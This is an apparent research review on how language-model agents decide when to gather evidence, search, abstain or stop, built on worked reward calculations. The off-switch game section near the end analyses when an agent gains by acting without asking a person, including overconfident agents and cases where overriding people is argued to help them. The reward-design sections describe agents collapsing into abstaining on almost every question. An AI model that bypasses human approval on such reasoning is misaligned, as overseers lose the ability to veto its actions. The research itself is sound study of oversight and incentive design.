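The trained agent always tested first at all four price ratios that Ding and colleagues tried. The untrained model did too, so training did not create the habit. Training lowered the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13, raised accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7%, and increased the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it did not teach the agent that it could sometimes skip testing altogether.

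The discount should have discouraged this habit when each test reduced the reward by a relatively large amount. A likely reason it didn't is that GRPO can reinforce only what the agent already tries. If no attempt in a group begins with the code, the agent can't learn that doing so is sometimes better. Norman and Clune described a similar problem, except that here the missing behavior is the quick one. In support of this explanation, the agent that also received estimated probabilities for the layout varied its first move both before and after training.

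Ding and colleagues put more weight on a different explanation, that end-to-end training did not teach the agent how file names relate to layouts. Both explanations could be true, because an agent that doesn't know what a file name implies has less reason to guess.

The stated probabilities helped in the cases where the calculation above implies they should. The agent given them earned 0.022 more reward than the ordinary trained agent when the penalty for a run was half that for a test, and 0.012 more when the penalties were equal. At the two higher ratios of run penalty to test penalty, there was no reliable difference, because testing first was then a reasonable policy. A fixed policy that used the file name and always ran the code first did about as well as the trained agent, except when the run penalty was highest. So most of the benefit in this task comes from making a decent guess and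 acting on it.

Bad probability estimates can be worse than none. When Ding and colleagues corrupted the estimates so that the value rated most likely was correct only 52% of the time, the agent's average reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 for an agent given no estimates. When the estimates assigned 95% probability to wrong values, the average fell to 0.203. Designers should check such estimates against outcomes before giving them to an agent.

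### Recognizing that the evidence is sufficient

Another approach is to train the stopping decision directly, for example by teaching the model to imitate conversations that stopped at a good moment. Liu and colleagues point out that good stopping points tend to come late, so the model may learn to stop when a conversation is long, regardless of its content.

Their method, CaRT, removes that shortcut with pairs of nearly identical conversations. In the medical task, a separate model attempts a diagnosis 50 times after every question, which gives a success rate for each point in the conversation. The method then proceeds in four steps:

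1. Find a question whose answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and label the conversation up to there "stop".
2. Replace that last question with a different one, repeating until the success rate is below 30%, and label the new version "continue".
3. Have GPT-4o write a short explanation of why each label is right.
4. Fine-tune a small model to produce the explanation and then the decision.

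The two conversations in a pair have the same length and differ only in the last exchange, so the model can tell them apart only by what the patient said.

A model that asks more questions will usually lead to better diagnoses even if it stops at random, so Liu and colleagues compared each model with a rule that always stops after that model's average number of questions. The untrained model and one trained on ordinary examples did little better than this rule. CaRT clearly beat it, and stopped more often at the exact question that made the diagnosis possible. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, CaRT's lead shrank and the other two models did worse than the rule.

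In three example conversations, the model trained on ordinary examples became steadily more likely to stop as the conversation went on, regardless of the patient's answers. The models trained on pairs became much more likely to stop at the point where the success rate jumped. This is good evidence that the pairs worked as intended.

The evidence for the written explanations is weaker. They improved the overall results, but the full method did worse on a test of 102 conversations, half of which contained the crucial answer. It classified 66% correctly, compared with 85% for the model trained on pairs alone. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations produce internal representations that generalize better, since a simple classifier did better when trained on the full method's representations. That comparison used about 30 test conversations, and the margins of error overlap widely.

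CaRT applies the same idea to mathematics, where the model decides after each stretch of reasoning whether to answer. The "stop" examples were points where answering led to more correct answers than reasoning further, and the "continue" examples were earlier points in the same solutions. On competition problems from 2025, the model trained with CaRT answered more problems correctly than the untrained model and wrote less. For one of the two base models, training without these pairs gave worse results than stopping at a fixed length.

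CaRT doesn't account for how long a question takes to answer. Liu and colleagues define the goal with a discount factor, but the labels depend only on success rates. The trained model would therefore stop at the same place whether the next answer took a second or, as with a blood test, a week. A designer could account for the delay by labeling a point "continue" only if the later success rate, after discounting, is higher than the present one.

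The medical model's conversations became longer after reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 for stopping when the success rate was at least half, +1 for continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. The conversations may have become longer because the reward has no separate penalty for each question, and because it gives +1 for continuing at a low success rate even when no further question would help.

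### Choosing between a question and a shot

In Battleship, a player fires at squares on a grid to find hidden ships. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a game for two partners. The captain can fire up to 40 shots at an 8-by-8 board and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The spotter, who sees the whole board, answers them. Shots also gather some evidence, since a miss rules out a square.

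The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had three language models play captain on the same boards. They scored each game from 0 to 1 by combining the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

People scored 0.615 on average and asked 8.2 of the 15 questions allowed. Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak model, asked 14.9 and scored 0.367. It usually used all its questions before firing, and 18.5% of them could not have given it new information. GPT-4o behaved similarly and scored 0.450. GPT-5 asked 8.0 questions and scored 0.716. Like the people, it asked several questions early and kept some for later, when earlier shots had changed what was worth knowing.

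A simple program that asked no questions did as well as the people, with a score of 0.614. It considered boards that fit the shots so far and fired at the square most likely to contain a ship. So asking questions is not in itself a sign of skill. An answer helps only if the player then chooses better shots, which the weaker models often failed to do.

Grand and colleagues tested this by taking over the models' decisions one at a time. Their procedure keeps a large sample of possible boards and gives more weight to those that agree with the answers so far, allowing for some wrong answers. It can then do three things:

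- choose, from several questions the model suggests, the one expected to reduce uncertainty most
- fire at the square most likely to contain a ship
- decide whether to ask or fire, by asking only if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer is higher than the chance of a hit now

Under the last rule, if the best shot has a 30% chance of hitting, a question is worth asking only if it is expected to raise that chance above about 31.6%.

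| Decisions made by the procedure | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Questions, shots and when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Asking better questions hardly helped on its own, even though it nearly doubled the information Llama-4-Scout got from each question. Most of the improvement came from better shots, and good questions became more useful once their answers were used to choose the shots. When all three decisions were handed over, each of the two weaker models beat GPT-5 in about two-thirds of matched games. GPT-5 gained almost nothing, probably because it was already making these decisions well.

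The rule for when to ask added only 0.02 to 0.03. The models still used nearly all 15 questions, but the rule spread them through the game.

This experiment is weaker evidence about when to stop than it might seem, because asking questions didn't use up shots or lower the score. A captain who used answers well had little reason to leave any unasked, so judged by score alone, people stopped asking too soon. Pairs who asked more also scored higher, though this may be because more careful players do both. But typing a question and waiting for a stranger's reply takes time and effort, and the participants' pay depended on hits and misses, not on how long a game took. Stopping at eight questions may have been sensible given that time and effort, which the score doesn't include.

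The procedure also needs a program that can generate possible boards, which is easy to write for Battleship but hard for most real tasks. It transferred to Guess Who?, a game in which the player has eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%. However, that game involves no decision about when to stop, since the player might as well use all eight questions.

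### Searching for answers that do not exist

Liu and colleagues excluded from their tests any conversation in which the diagnosis was nearly hopeless at every point. A deployed agent can't avoid hopeless questions, and searching too much does the most damage on them.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Some contain a false assumption, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Others leave out something essential, such as which Georgia is meant. The right response to these is to decline, point out the problem or ask for clarification.

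Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% (a relative gain of 24.0%) and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7% (a relative loss of 12.8%). Much of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped by an average of only about 2.5 points.

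If a right answer and a correct abstention count equally, search still helped overall. Based on the nine-model averages, it would do harm only if about two-thirds of the questions had no answer. But search doubled the number of tokens used per correct response, from 382 to 765, when Xie and colleagues counted each search as 500 tokens.

As the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and leveled off after about seven, while correct abstention kept falling and the cost kept rising. Increasing reasoning effort from low to high had a similar effect. It raised accuracy on answerable questions by half a point, lowered correct abstention by 1.2 points and nearly tripled the cost.

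Part of the explanation is that web pages and encyclopedias mostly record what people know. Few pages state that nobody knows who will win the 2030 World Cup, so an agent looking for an answer finds related pages and may take the lack of an answer as a reason to search again. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every document they retrieved suggested that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not fully explain the difference. Adding ten artificial documents per question to point out the problem raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked them highly.

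Changing the prompt worked better. Telling the models that declining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% on average and cut the expense by about a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Much of the excess searching therefore seems to come from models treating an answer as the only acceptable result. A penalty for each step would reduce the number of searches, but it wouldn't make clear that the agent may stop without an answer.

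### Charging only for needless searches

A flat charge for each search has another drawback, which is that it discourages necessary and unnecessary searches alike. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, designed a reward that tries to separate them. It relies on two estimates. The first, b, is the probability that the model could have answered without searching. The second, d, is the probability that its answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved text. Small classifiers compute both from the model's internal activations. The reward for a correct answer is

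without searching: 1 + α × b
after searching: 1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − η × (1 if the agent searched more than once, otherwise 0)

The designer sets the weights α, λ and η. Wrong answers always earn less than right ones, so an agent can't gain by skipping a search it needs and answering wrongly.

Suppose α and λ are 0.5 and η is 0.1. For a question the model almost certainly knows, with b at 0.9 and d at 0.5, the reward is 1.45 for a direct answer and 1.03 for an answer after searching. For a question it probably doesn't know, with b at 0.1 and d at 0.9, the reward for a correct answer is about 1.41 after one search and 1.31 after several, while a direct answer that happens to be correct gets only 1.05. The first search carries no penalty, and the penalty for repeated searching is the same for two searches as for four.

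Cheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 with this reward and compared them with models trained by other methods. One of these methods was Search-R1, which rewards correct answers and, in this version, adds a bonus for answering directly. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Searches per question | Accuracy, 7B model | Searches per question |
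|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with search | 25.0% | 2.2 | 35.2% | 2.2 |
| Search-R1 | 35.2% | 3.3 | 41.7% | 3.1 |
| Search-G1 | 45.3% | 2.1 | 51.2% | 1.9 |

Search-R1 made the models search about 40 to 50% more than before training, despite the bonus for direct answers. Search-G1 gave higher accuracy with fewer searches than the untrained models used. Its lead over the best of the ten other training methods was about 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

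On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the smaller model averaged 2.8 searches and 36.8% accuracy with the full reward. Without the penalty for repeated searching, it averaged 3.6 searches and 33.8% accuracy. In this case, penalizing delay made the agent both quicker and more accurate, which fits the finding that extra text can mislead a language model. Without the term that rewards using the evidence, the model averaged 2.0 searches and 35.4% accuracy, and its answers depended less on what it had read. The penalty therefore reduced searching while the evidence term increased it, and accuracy was highest with both.

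Whether a search is needless also changes during training, because the model's knowledge and habits change. Cheng and colleagues refitted the classifiers every 25 updates. Without refitting, the estimate of whether the model needed to search was no better than chance after 150 updates, and the agent trained with these outdated estimates searched more and was less accurate. Labeling certain questions in advance as not needing a search could cause the same problem.

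Every question in these experiments had a known answer, and the reward gives no separate credit for declining to answer. An agent trained this way learns to skip searches when it already knows the answer, but it has no reason to stop searching when a question has no known answer.

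## Setting the payment for abstaining

The obvious remedy for the over-searching that Xie and colleagues found is to reward the agent for abstaining. The size of the reward determines how sure the agent must be before it answers and whether gathering evidence is worthwhile.

### How sure the agent must be

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and abstaining earns a. An agent with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is more than a only if

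p > (a + L)/(1 + L)

| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Equal reward and penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Larger penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Payment without a penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model a confidence target t and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which makes t the threshold. A target of 75% therefore needs a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, which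 would put the threshold at 67%.)

As one would expect, training on correctness alone makes an agent abstain less often. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a search agent before and after such training. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of questions on which it said "I don't know" fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. Among the questions it did answer, it was right 53% of the time, barely more than the 51% before training.

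In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the second scheme in the table, which fixes the threshold at 50%. They also tried other payments for abstaining, keeping the penalty at 1. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered factual questions using retrieved documents. A payment of −1 treats abstaining like a wrong answer, so it amounts to right-or-wrong grading.

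| Payment for abstaining | Threshold in theory | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The untrained model was right 48.8% of the time and wrong 43.5%, so every version improved on it.

The formula predicts which answers an agent should give up as the payment rises. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 should remove answers that have a 50 to 75% chance of being right. The model gave up 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the lost answers were right. Raising the payment from −0.5 to 0 should remove answers that have a 25 to 50% chance of being right, but only about 13% of the lost answers were right, so the model with the payment of −0.5 was still guessing on many questions where it should have abstained.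 Some of the difference may be noise because the models were trained separately.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they scored the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which assumes that abstaining is worth 0. If abstaining is worth 0.5, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with a reward of 0 scores 49.2. The reward should therefore match what abstaining is worth to the user, which depends on what happens to the question after the model abstains.

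Stating the payoffs in a prompt is a much less reliable way to set the threshold. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered factual questions after reading that a right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. About 42% of its answers were wrong. When a wrong answer lost 100, the model should have answered only when more than 99% sure, but the share of wrong answers hardly changed. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, abstaining was always the better choice. The model still answered some questions, and 28.5% of those answers were wrong.

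### Abstaining as a way to finish early

The threshold tells an agent what to do with the evidence it has. To decide whether to gather more, the agent also has to consider the step cost. Take the two servers again, equally likely to be at fault, with looks that are right 70% of the time. A wrong answer now loses 1, and each look costs 0.2. The agent can

- name a server at once, for 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average
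- look once and name the server it points to, for 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2
- abstain at once, for a

Looking until one server has a lead of two would make the agent more accurate, but the extra looks would lose more reward than the added accuracy would gain. The agent should therefore look if the reward for abstaining is below 0.2 and abstain without looking if it is above 0.2.

Suppose the reward for abstaining is 0.3. The formula then puts the threshold for answering at 65%. A single look would make the agent 70% sure, so an agent that had already looked would answer, with an expected reward of 0.4. But looking reduces the reward by 0.2, so an agent that hasn't looked yet can expect only 0.2 from looking and then answering, compared with 0.3 from abstaining immediately. It therefore abstains, even though a single look would have made it sure enough to meet the designer's threshold.

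A lower step cost makes looking worthwhile at higher payments.

| Step cost | Best plan if the agent looks | Chance of being right | Abstain at once if the payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | One look | 70% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | Wait for a lead of two | 84.5% | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | Wait for a lead of three | 92.7% | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | Wait for a lead of four | 96.7% | 0.75 |

A designer can't correct a badly set delay penalty by changing the payment for abstaining. Suppose the true penalty is 0.05 per step and abstaining is truly worth 0.3. The best policy gathers evidence until one answer leads by three, and it earns 0.53. If the designer sets the penalty at 0.2 and the payment at 0.3, the agent abstains immediately and earns 0.3. If the designer lowers the payment to 0.1, the agent looks once and answers, with a 30% error rate and a true value of 0.35. No payment produces the best policy while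 the penalty is 0.2, so the designer has to set the penalty and the payment together.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers can also discourage the agent from gathering evidence if it is allowed to abstain. If the agent has to name a server, a larger penalty makes evidence more valuable. Raising L from 1 to 3 doubles the highest step cost at which a look is worthwhile, from 0.4 to 0.8. If the agent can abstain for 0, the same change lowers that limit from 0.4 to about 0.11. The agent no longer needs evidence to avoid a risky guess, because it can abstain, and it loses more if it looks and still answers wrongly. A designer who raises the penalty to encourage careful checking may therefore get an agent that abstains without looking.

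The same choice comes up while a model is reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, stop a model as soon as its estimated chance of finishing with a right answer falls below the payment for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A small network estimates that chance from the model's internal activations. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answered 16% of a set of olympiad problems correctly. When this rule made it abstain on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler methods that abstained equally often.

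The reward used by Davidov and colleagues has no penalty for length, so the payment for abstaining alone determines how soon the model gives up. Their rule can stop too early because it compares abstaining now with finishing the answer and ignores the option of abstaining later, which is a version of the one-step planning trap. Suppose the chance of success is 30%, and another page of reasoning will either raise it to 60% or reduce it to 0, with equal probability. If the payment for abstaining is 0.4, the rule stops at once. Writing the page and then choosing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so stopping now is right only if avoiding the extra page is worth more than 0.1. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can have this value, and show that their rule does at least as well as deciding at a later fixed checkpoint if reasoning that has gone badly never recovers.

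### How a small payment can teach an agent to answer nothing

A small reward for abstaining can lead an agent to abstain on almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent from scratch with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. In theory, an agent with this reward should abstain only when it is less than 5% sure, but this one abstained on 99.9% of questions. When abstaining earned nothing, the same training produced an agent that abstained on 1.7% and answered 49.3% correctly.

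The agent did not collapse in this way if it first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Even with a reward of 0.20 for abstaining, it abstained on only 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly.

The likely explanation is a learning trap like the one Norman and Clune described for exploration. An agent that searches badly earns little by searching, so training makes it abstain more. It then searches less and never gets good enough at it to earn more than it would by abstaining. Zhang and colleagues add that abstaining is much easier to learn than a search with several steps. The agent taught by example avoided the trap because it already answered 53.0% of test questions correctly before reinforcement learning began.

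Group normalization probably made the trap much worse. Zhang and colleagues compared 16 attempts at each question. If 15 attempts fail and one abstains, abstaining gets an advantage of +3.87, whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9. If eight of the other 15 are right, abstaining for a reward of 0.05 gets an advantage of −0.91. If every question is one of these two kinds, abstaining has a positive average advantage once the agent always gets about 19% of the questions wrong. In expected reward, abstaining on everything is better than answering everything only if that share is above 90%.

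An ideal agent would abstain only on hopeless questions. But early in training, a model may be unable to tell which questions are hopeless, and an update that makes it abstain on one question can make it abstain on others too. If it eventually abstains on all 16 attempts, they all get the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the reward no longer changes its behavior.

Liu, Yin and colleagues saw a milder version in a 3-billion-parameter search agent. They gave a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", but only if none of the attempts at that question was right. The agent still learned to abstain on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than without the reward. To fix this, they withhold the reward early in training unless the agent abstains on fewer than 5% of attempts, and turn it on fully when accuracy stops improving. Even then, they withhold it on questions where the agent's attempts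 produce many different answers, since the agent may still be working toward the right one.

Many designers also penalize an agent for drifting from its original behavior, and might expect that to prevent a collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that it may not. If the agent answers with probability q, training multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull back toward the original behavior by q(1 − q). This factor is 0.25 when the agent answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull fades just when the designer needs it. The average reward still rises toward 0 because the agent makes fewer penalized mistakes, so the training curve appears to show progress.

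The proof doesn't cover every model, because it assumes that answering everything would lose reward on average and that all questions share a limited internal signal of confidence. But when Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for errors, within ten updates it stopped answering questions it could still solve. They also show that group normalization can change the confidence threshold for answering. When at most one attempt in a group gives an answer, that attempt's advantage depends on whether the answer is right but not on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should make the agent answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but in such groups training favors answering above 50%.

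### Payments that depend on the question

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, sets a different payment for each question. They first train an agent without any payment for abstaining and measure its success rate p on each training question, counting anything below 5% as 5%. The basic payment is then

1 − p^γ

Here γ is the paper's "courage" factor, a number between 0 and 1, rather than a discount factor. A lower γ reduces the reward for abstaining, which encourages the agent to answer. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.21 at 30% and 0.02 at 90%. An agent that knew only its success rate on each question should then answer when that rate is above about 25%. With γ at 1, the threshold is 50%.

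A second adjustment guards against collapse. If the agent abstains more often across a batch of questions than the success rates imply, the payment falls, approaching −1 in the extreme case. If the agent abstains too rarely, the payment rises.

The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require several facts. The first column shows whether each of the four agents had first learned from examples.

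| Training | Right | Abstained | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no payment | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL (γ = 0.2) | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Examples first, no payment | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Examples first, AWA-RL (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

For the agent taught by example, AWA-RL reduced right answers by 2.3 points and wrong answers by about 16. If abstaining is worth 0, this is an improvement whenever the harm from a wrong answer is at least 15% of the benefit from a right one. AWA-RL also did better than the fixed reward of 0.20 for abstaining, which led to fewer right answers and a lower success rate among the answers given.

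The main weakness is that the reward for abstaining depends on the question, not on what the agent found. Suppose an agent usually answers a question correctly 90% of the time, but this time its searches find nothing useful and its chance falls to 10%. Abstaining earns 0.02, so guessing has the higher expected reward. The method also needs an extra run over the training questions to estimate success rates, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on only one 7-billion-parameter model.

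*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra run by using the attempts that group training already produces. It gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and sets the payment for abstaining at 1 − 2p, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts that gave an answer. This payment is 1 if every answer is wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right.

This scheme keeps TruthRL's threshold at 50%, although Pan and colleagues present it as an improvement on that fixed threshold. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the abstention reward of 1 − 2p is larger only when p is below 50%. The scheme does double the difference between abstaining and answering. At a 30% success rate, abstaining is better by 0.4 under TruthRL's scheme and by 0.8 under this one, so training more strongly rewards separating easy questions from hard ones.

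Adding this abstention term directly to the reward reduced accuracy by 0.76 points compared with TruthRL. On hard questions it raised the group's average reward, which reduced the advantage of the few correct answers. TIAR therefore calculates advantages with TruthRL's rewards, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of attempts that abstained. In a single training run, this version scored better than TruthRL on a combined measure of when to abstain for 17 of 31 question sets, which is close to what chance would produce. The method can't help an agent that has already collapsed, because it needs at least one answer in the group to estimate p.

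### Teaching abstention through the price of a search

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, train an agent to abstain without rewarding it for abstaining. During training, the agent can answer from memory or search first, and each search reduces the reward for a right answer. After training, they remove the search tool and count any request to search as abstaining. The idea is that an agent will search, and accept the smaller reward, only when it has little confidence in its memory.

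The expected reward from searching acts as a payment for abstaining from answering from memory. If searching leads to a right answer 56% of the time and halves the reward, its expected reward is 0.28, so the agent should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is above 28%. A more accurate search tool or a smaller reduction in reward raises that threshold. If the designer removes the tool, the agent keeps the threshold that depended on it, so the designer should choose the reduction based on how the agent will finally be used.

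With a mild penalty for searching, the agent searched on 99.8% of the questions in Natural Questions, so it would have abstained on nearly all of them. With a strict penalty, it answered 36.4% from memory and got 57.4% of those right. An agent trained specifically to abstain performed about as well, getting 56.2% of its answers right and answering slightly more questions correctly overall (22.3% against 20.9%). Training that agent required labels showing in advance which questions it could answer, which the agent penalized for searching didn't need.

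Before reinforcement learning, Gul and colleagues showed the agent examples with different numbers of searches. Without those examples, the strict penalty taught the agent never to search on questions that combine several facts, and its accuracy was 27%, compared with about 53% with the examples. The agent committed too soon because it never found out how useful a second search could be.

The opposite happened when Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with a helper that always gave the right answer. Within 50 updates, every agent learned to ask the helper every time, although answering known questions from memory would have earned more. They conclude that rewarding abstention directly would fail too. Wei and colleagues' results show that this conclusion is too pessimistic, since their models abstained on some questions and answered others. A reward of 0 for abstaining gives agents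 much less incentive than a slightly reduced reward for a guaranteed right answer.

### Learning from the questions an agent declines

Abstaining causes these traps partly because the agent doesn't learn whether it could have answered. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang, Jin and Tan, 2024) studies a bandit problem, a repeated choice among uncertain options, in which the agent can still learn when it abstains. After choosing an option, the agent can decline its uncertain payoff in exchange for a fixed result. It still sees what the payoff would have been, so it can avoid a bad outcome and still learn about the option. Yang, Jin and Tan note that without this observation, abstaining would be the same as skipping the round.

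Che and colleagues' repair gives a language model the same advantage. During training, the model answers every question and states its confidence. It earns one reward for being right and another for the accuracy of its stated confidence, 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This second reward is a proper scoring rule, so stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.79 on this reward if it states 70%, but only 0.70 if it states 100%.

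The model abstains only after training, when its stated confidence is below (a + L)/(1 + L). In Che and colleagues' experiments, this gave more answers, higher accuracy and better confidence estimates than training the model to abstain directly. A designer can also change the payment or the penalty without retraining the model. But an agent can't decide whether to look further from a single confidence figure alone. An agent that is 50% sure should abstain if no more evidence is available, but keep looking if one quick search would settle the question.

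## Making it pay to ask a person first

A person can sometimes tell an agent what no search or test would reveal, such as whether anyone still needs an old file. The main drawback of asking is the wait for a reply. If the reward schedule deducts something for every minute that passes, asking can reduce the agent's reward more than any other evidence action, even when the person needs only a few seconds to answer.

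### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The same reasoning applies to any plan that a person can veto. It rests on four premises:

- The agent's goal is whatever is best for the person, but the agent is unsure whether its planned action would help or do harm.
- The person can't write down everything they want, but they can tell whether this action would help, and they allow it only if it would.
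- The agent can act without asking, propose the action and wait for a decision, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.
- Waiting takes nothing away from the payoff.

If U is the value of the action to the person, asking is worth this much more than the agent's best choice without asking:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent's expected gain from asking first is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks its action could either help or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same argument underlies Good's theorem on free evidence, where the evidence in this case is the person's decision.

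Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +1 and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting now is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. If the agent asks first, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 0.8 on average. But the agent does better to act without asking if waiting subtracts more than 0.4 from the reward, or multiplies it by a discount factor below 0.5.

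The table also includes a person who gives the wrong decision 10% of the time and an agent that estimates only a 2% chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Person errs | Act now | Ask | Highest price worth paying | Lowest γ that favors asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 10% of the time | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2% | never | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
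| 2% | 10% of the time | 0.94 | 0.88 | none | none |

As with the deleted archive, waiting is worth less when a mistake can be undone with little loss. If the bad outcome in the first row loses only 0.5, the most reward worth giving up to wait falls to 0.1.

### When the agent or the person is wrong

The last two rows contain the main objections to the game. An agent that is sure of itself gains nothing by asking a reliable person and expects to lose by asking an unreliable one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a completely certain agent. They reply that designers should make an agent's uncertainty match the evidence, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one gets little done.

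That advice is good but hard to follow. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20% and the agent believes it is 2%. With a delay penalty of 0.05, the agent won't ask, although asking would be worth 0.4. Language models can be as overconfident as the one Ding and colleagues tested, so overconfidence may be a more common reason for not asking than a high delay penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues largely accept the objection about unreliable people. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. With a 20% chance of harm, asking stops being worthwhile once the person errs more than a third of the time. Asking a person who approves every request without reading it doesn't help either, because the agent gets the same reward of 0.4 as it would without asking, minus the penalty for waiting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related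 result by Milli and colleagues that when people make mistakes, an agent with a good model of what they want can serve them better than one that always obeys. However, an overconfident agent is likely to overrate its model.

Asking can also go wrong when the agent and the person each know something the other doesn't. Suppose the agent has run a test showing that an action is safe, and the person, who hasn't seen the result, would sensibly block it. Asking then prevents a good action, even though the person reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that in such cases an agent may prefer to act without asking, whereas it can always defer without loss to a rational, fully informed person. Sending the test result with the question would solve this example, but the paper warns that simple measures meant to encourage deference can backfire.

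Another assumption of the game is that only the person can give the agent information. If the agent could learn just as much from a search, it would have no reason to wait for a person. That is fine when the designer wants only a correct decision. A designer who wants the person to keep control whatever the agent learns should require the person's approval, because adjusting how much information is worth to the agent can't ensure that control.

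### Training a model to respond to the price of a question

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price of a question in the prompt. The user's question might be how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's team or the women's. The assistant can pick one meaning, answer for several, or ask which one the user has in mind. Its reward is

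accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100 and asking carries a penalty of α points, so the assistant should ask when it expects the reply to raise accuracy by more than α. Before training, always asking raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by about 2 points in one data set and 10 in another, so a penalty of 20 exceeded the typical gain from asking.

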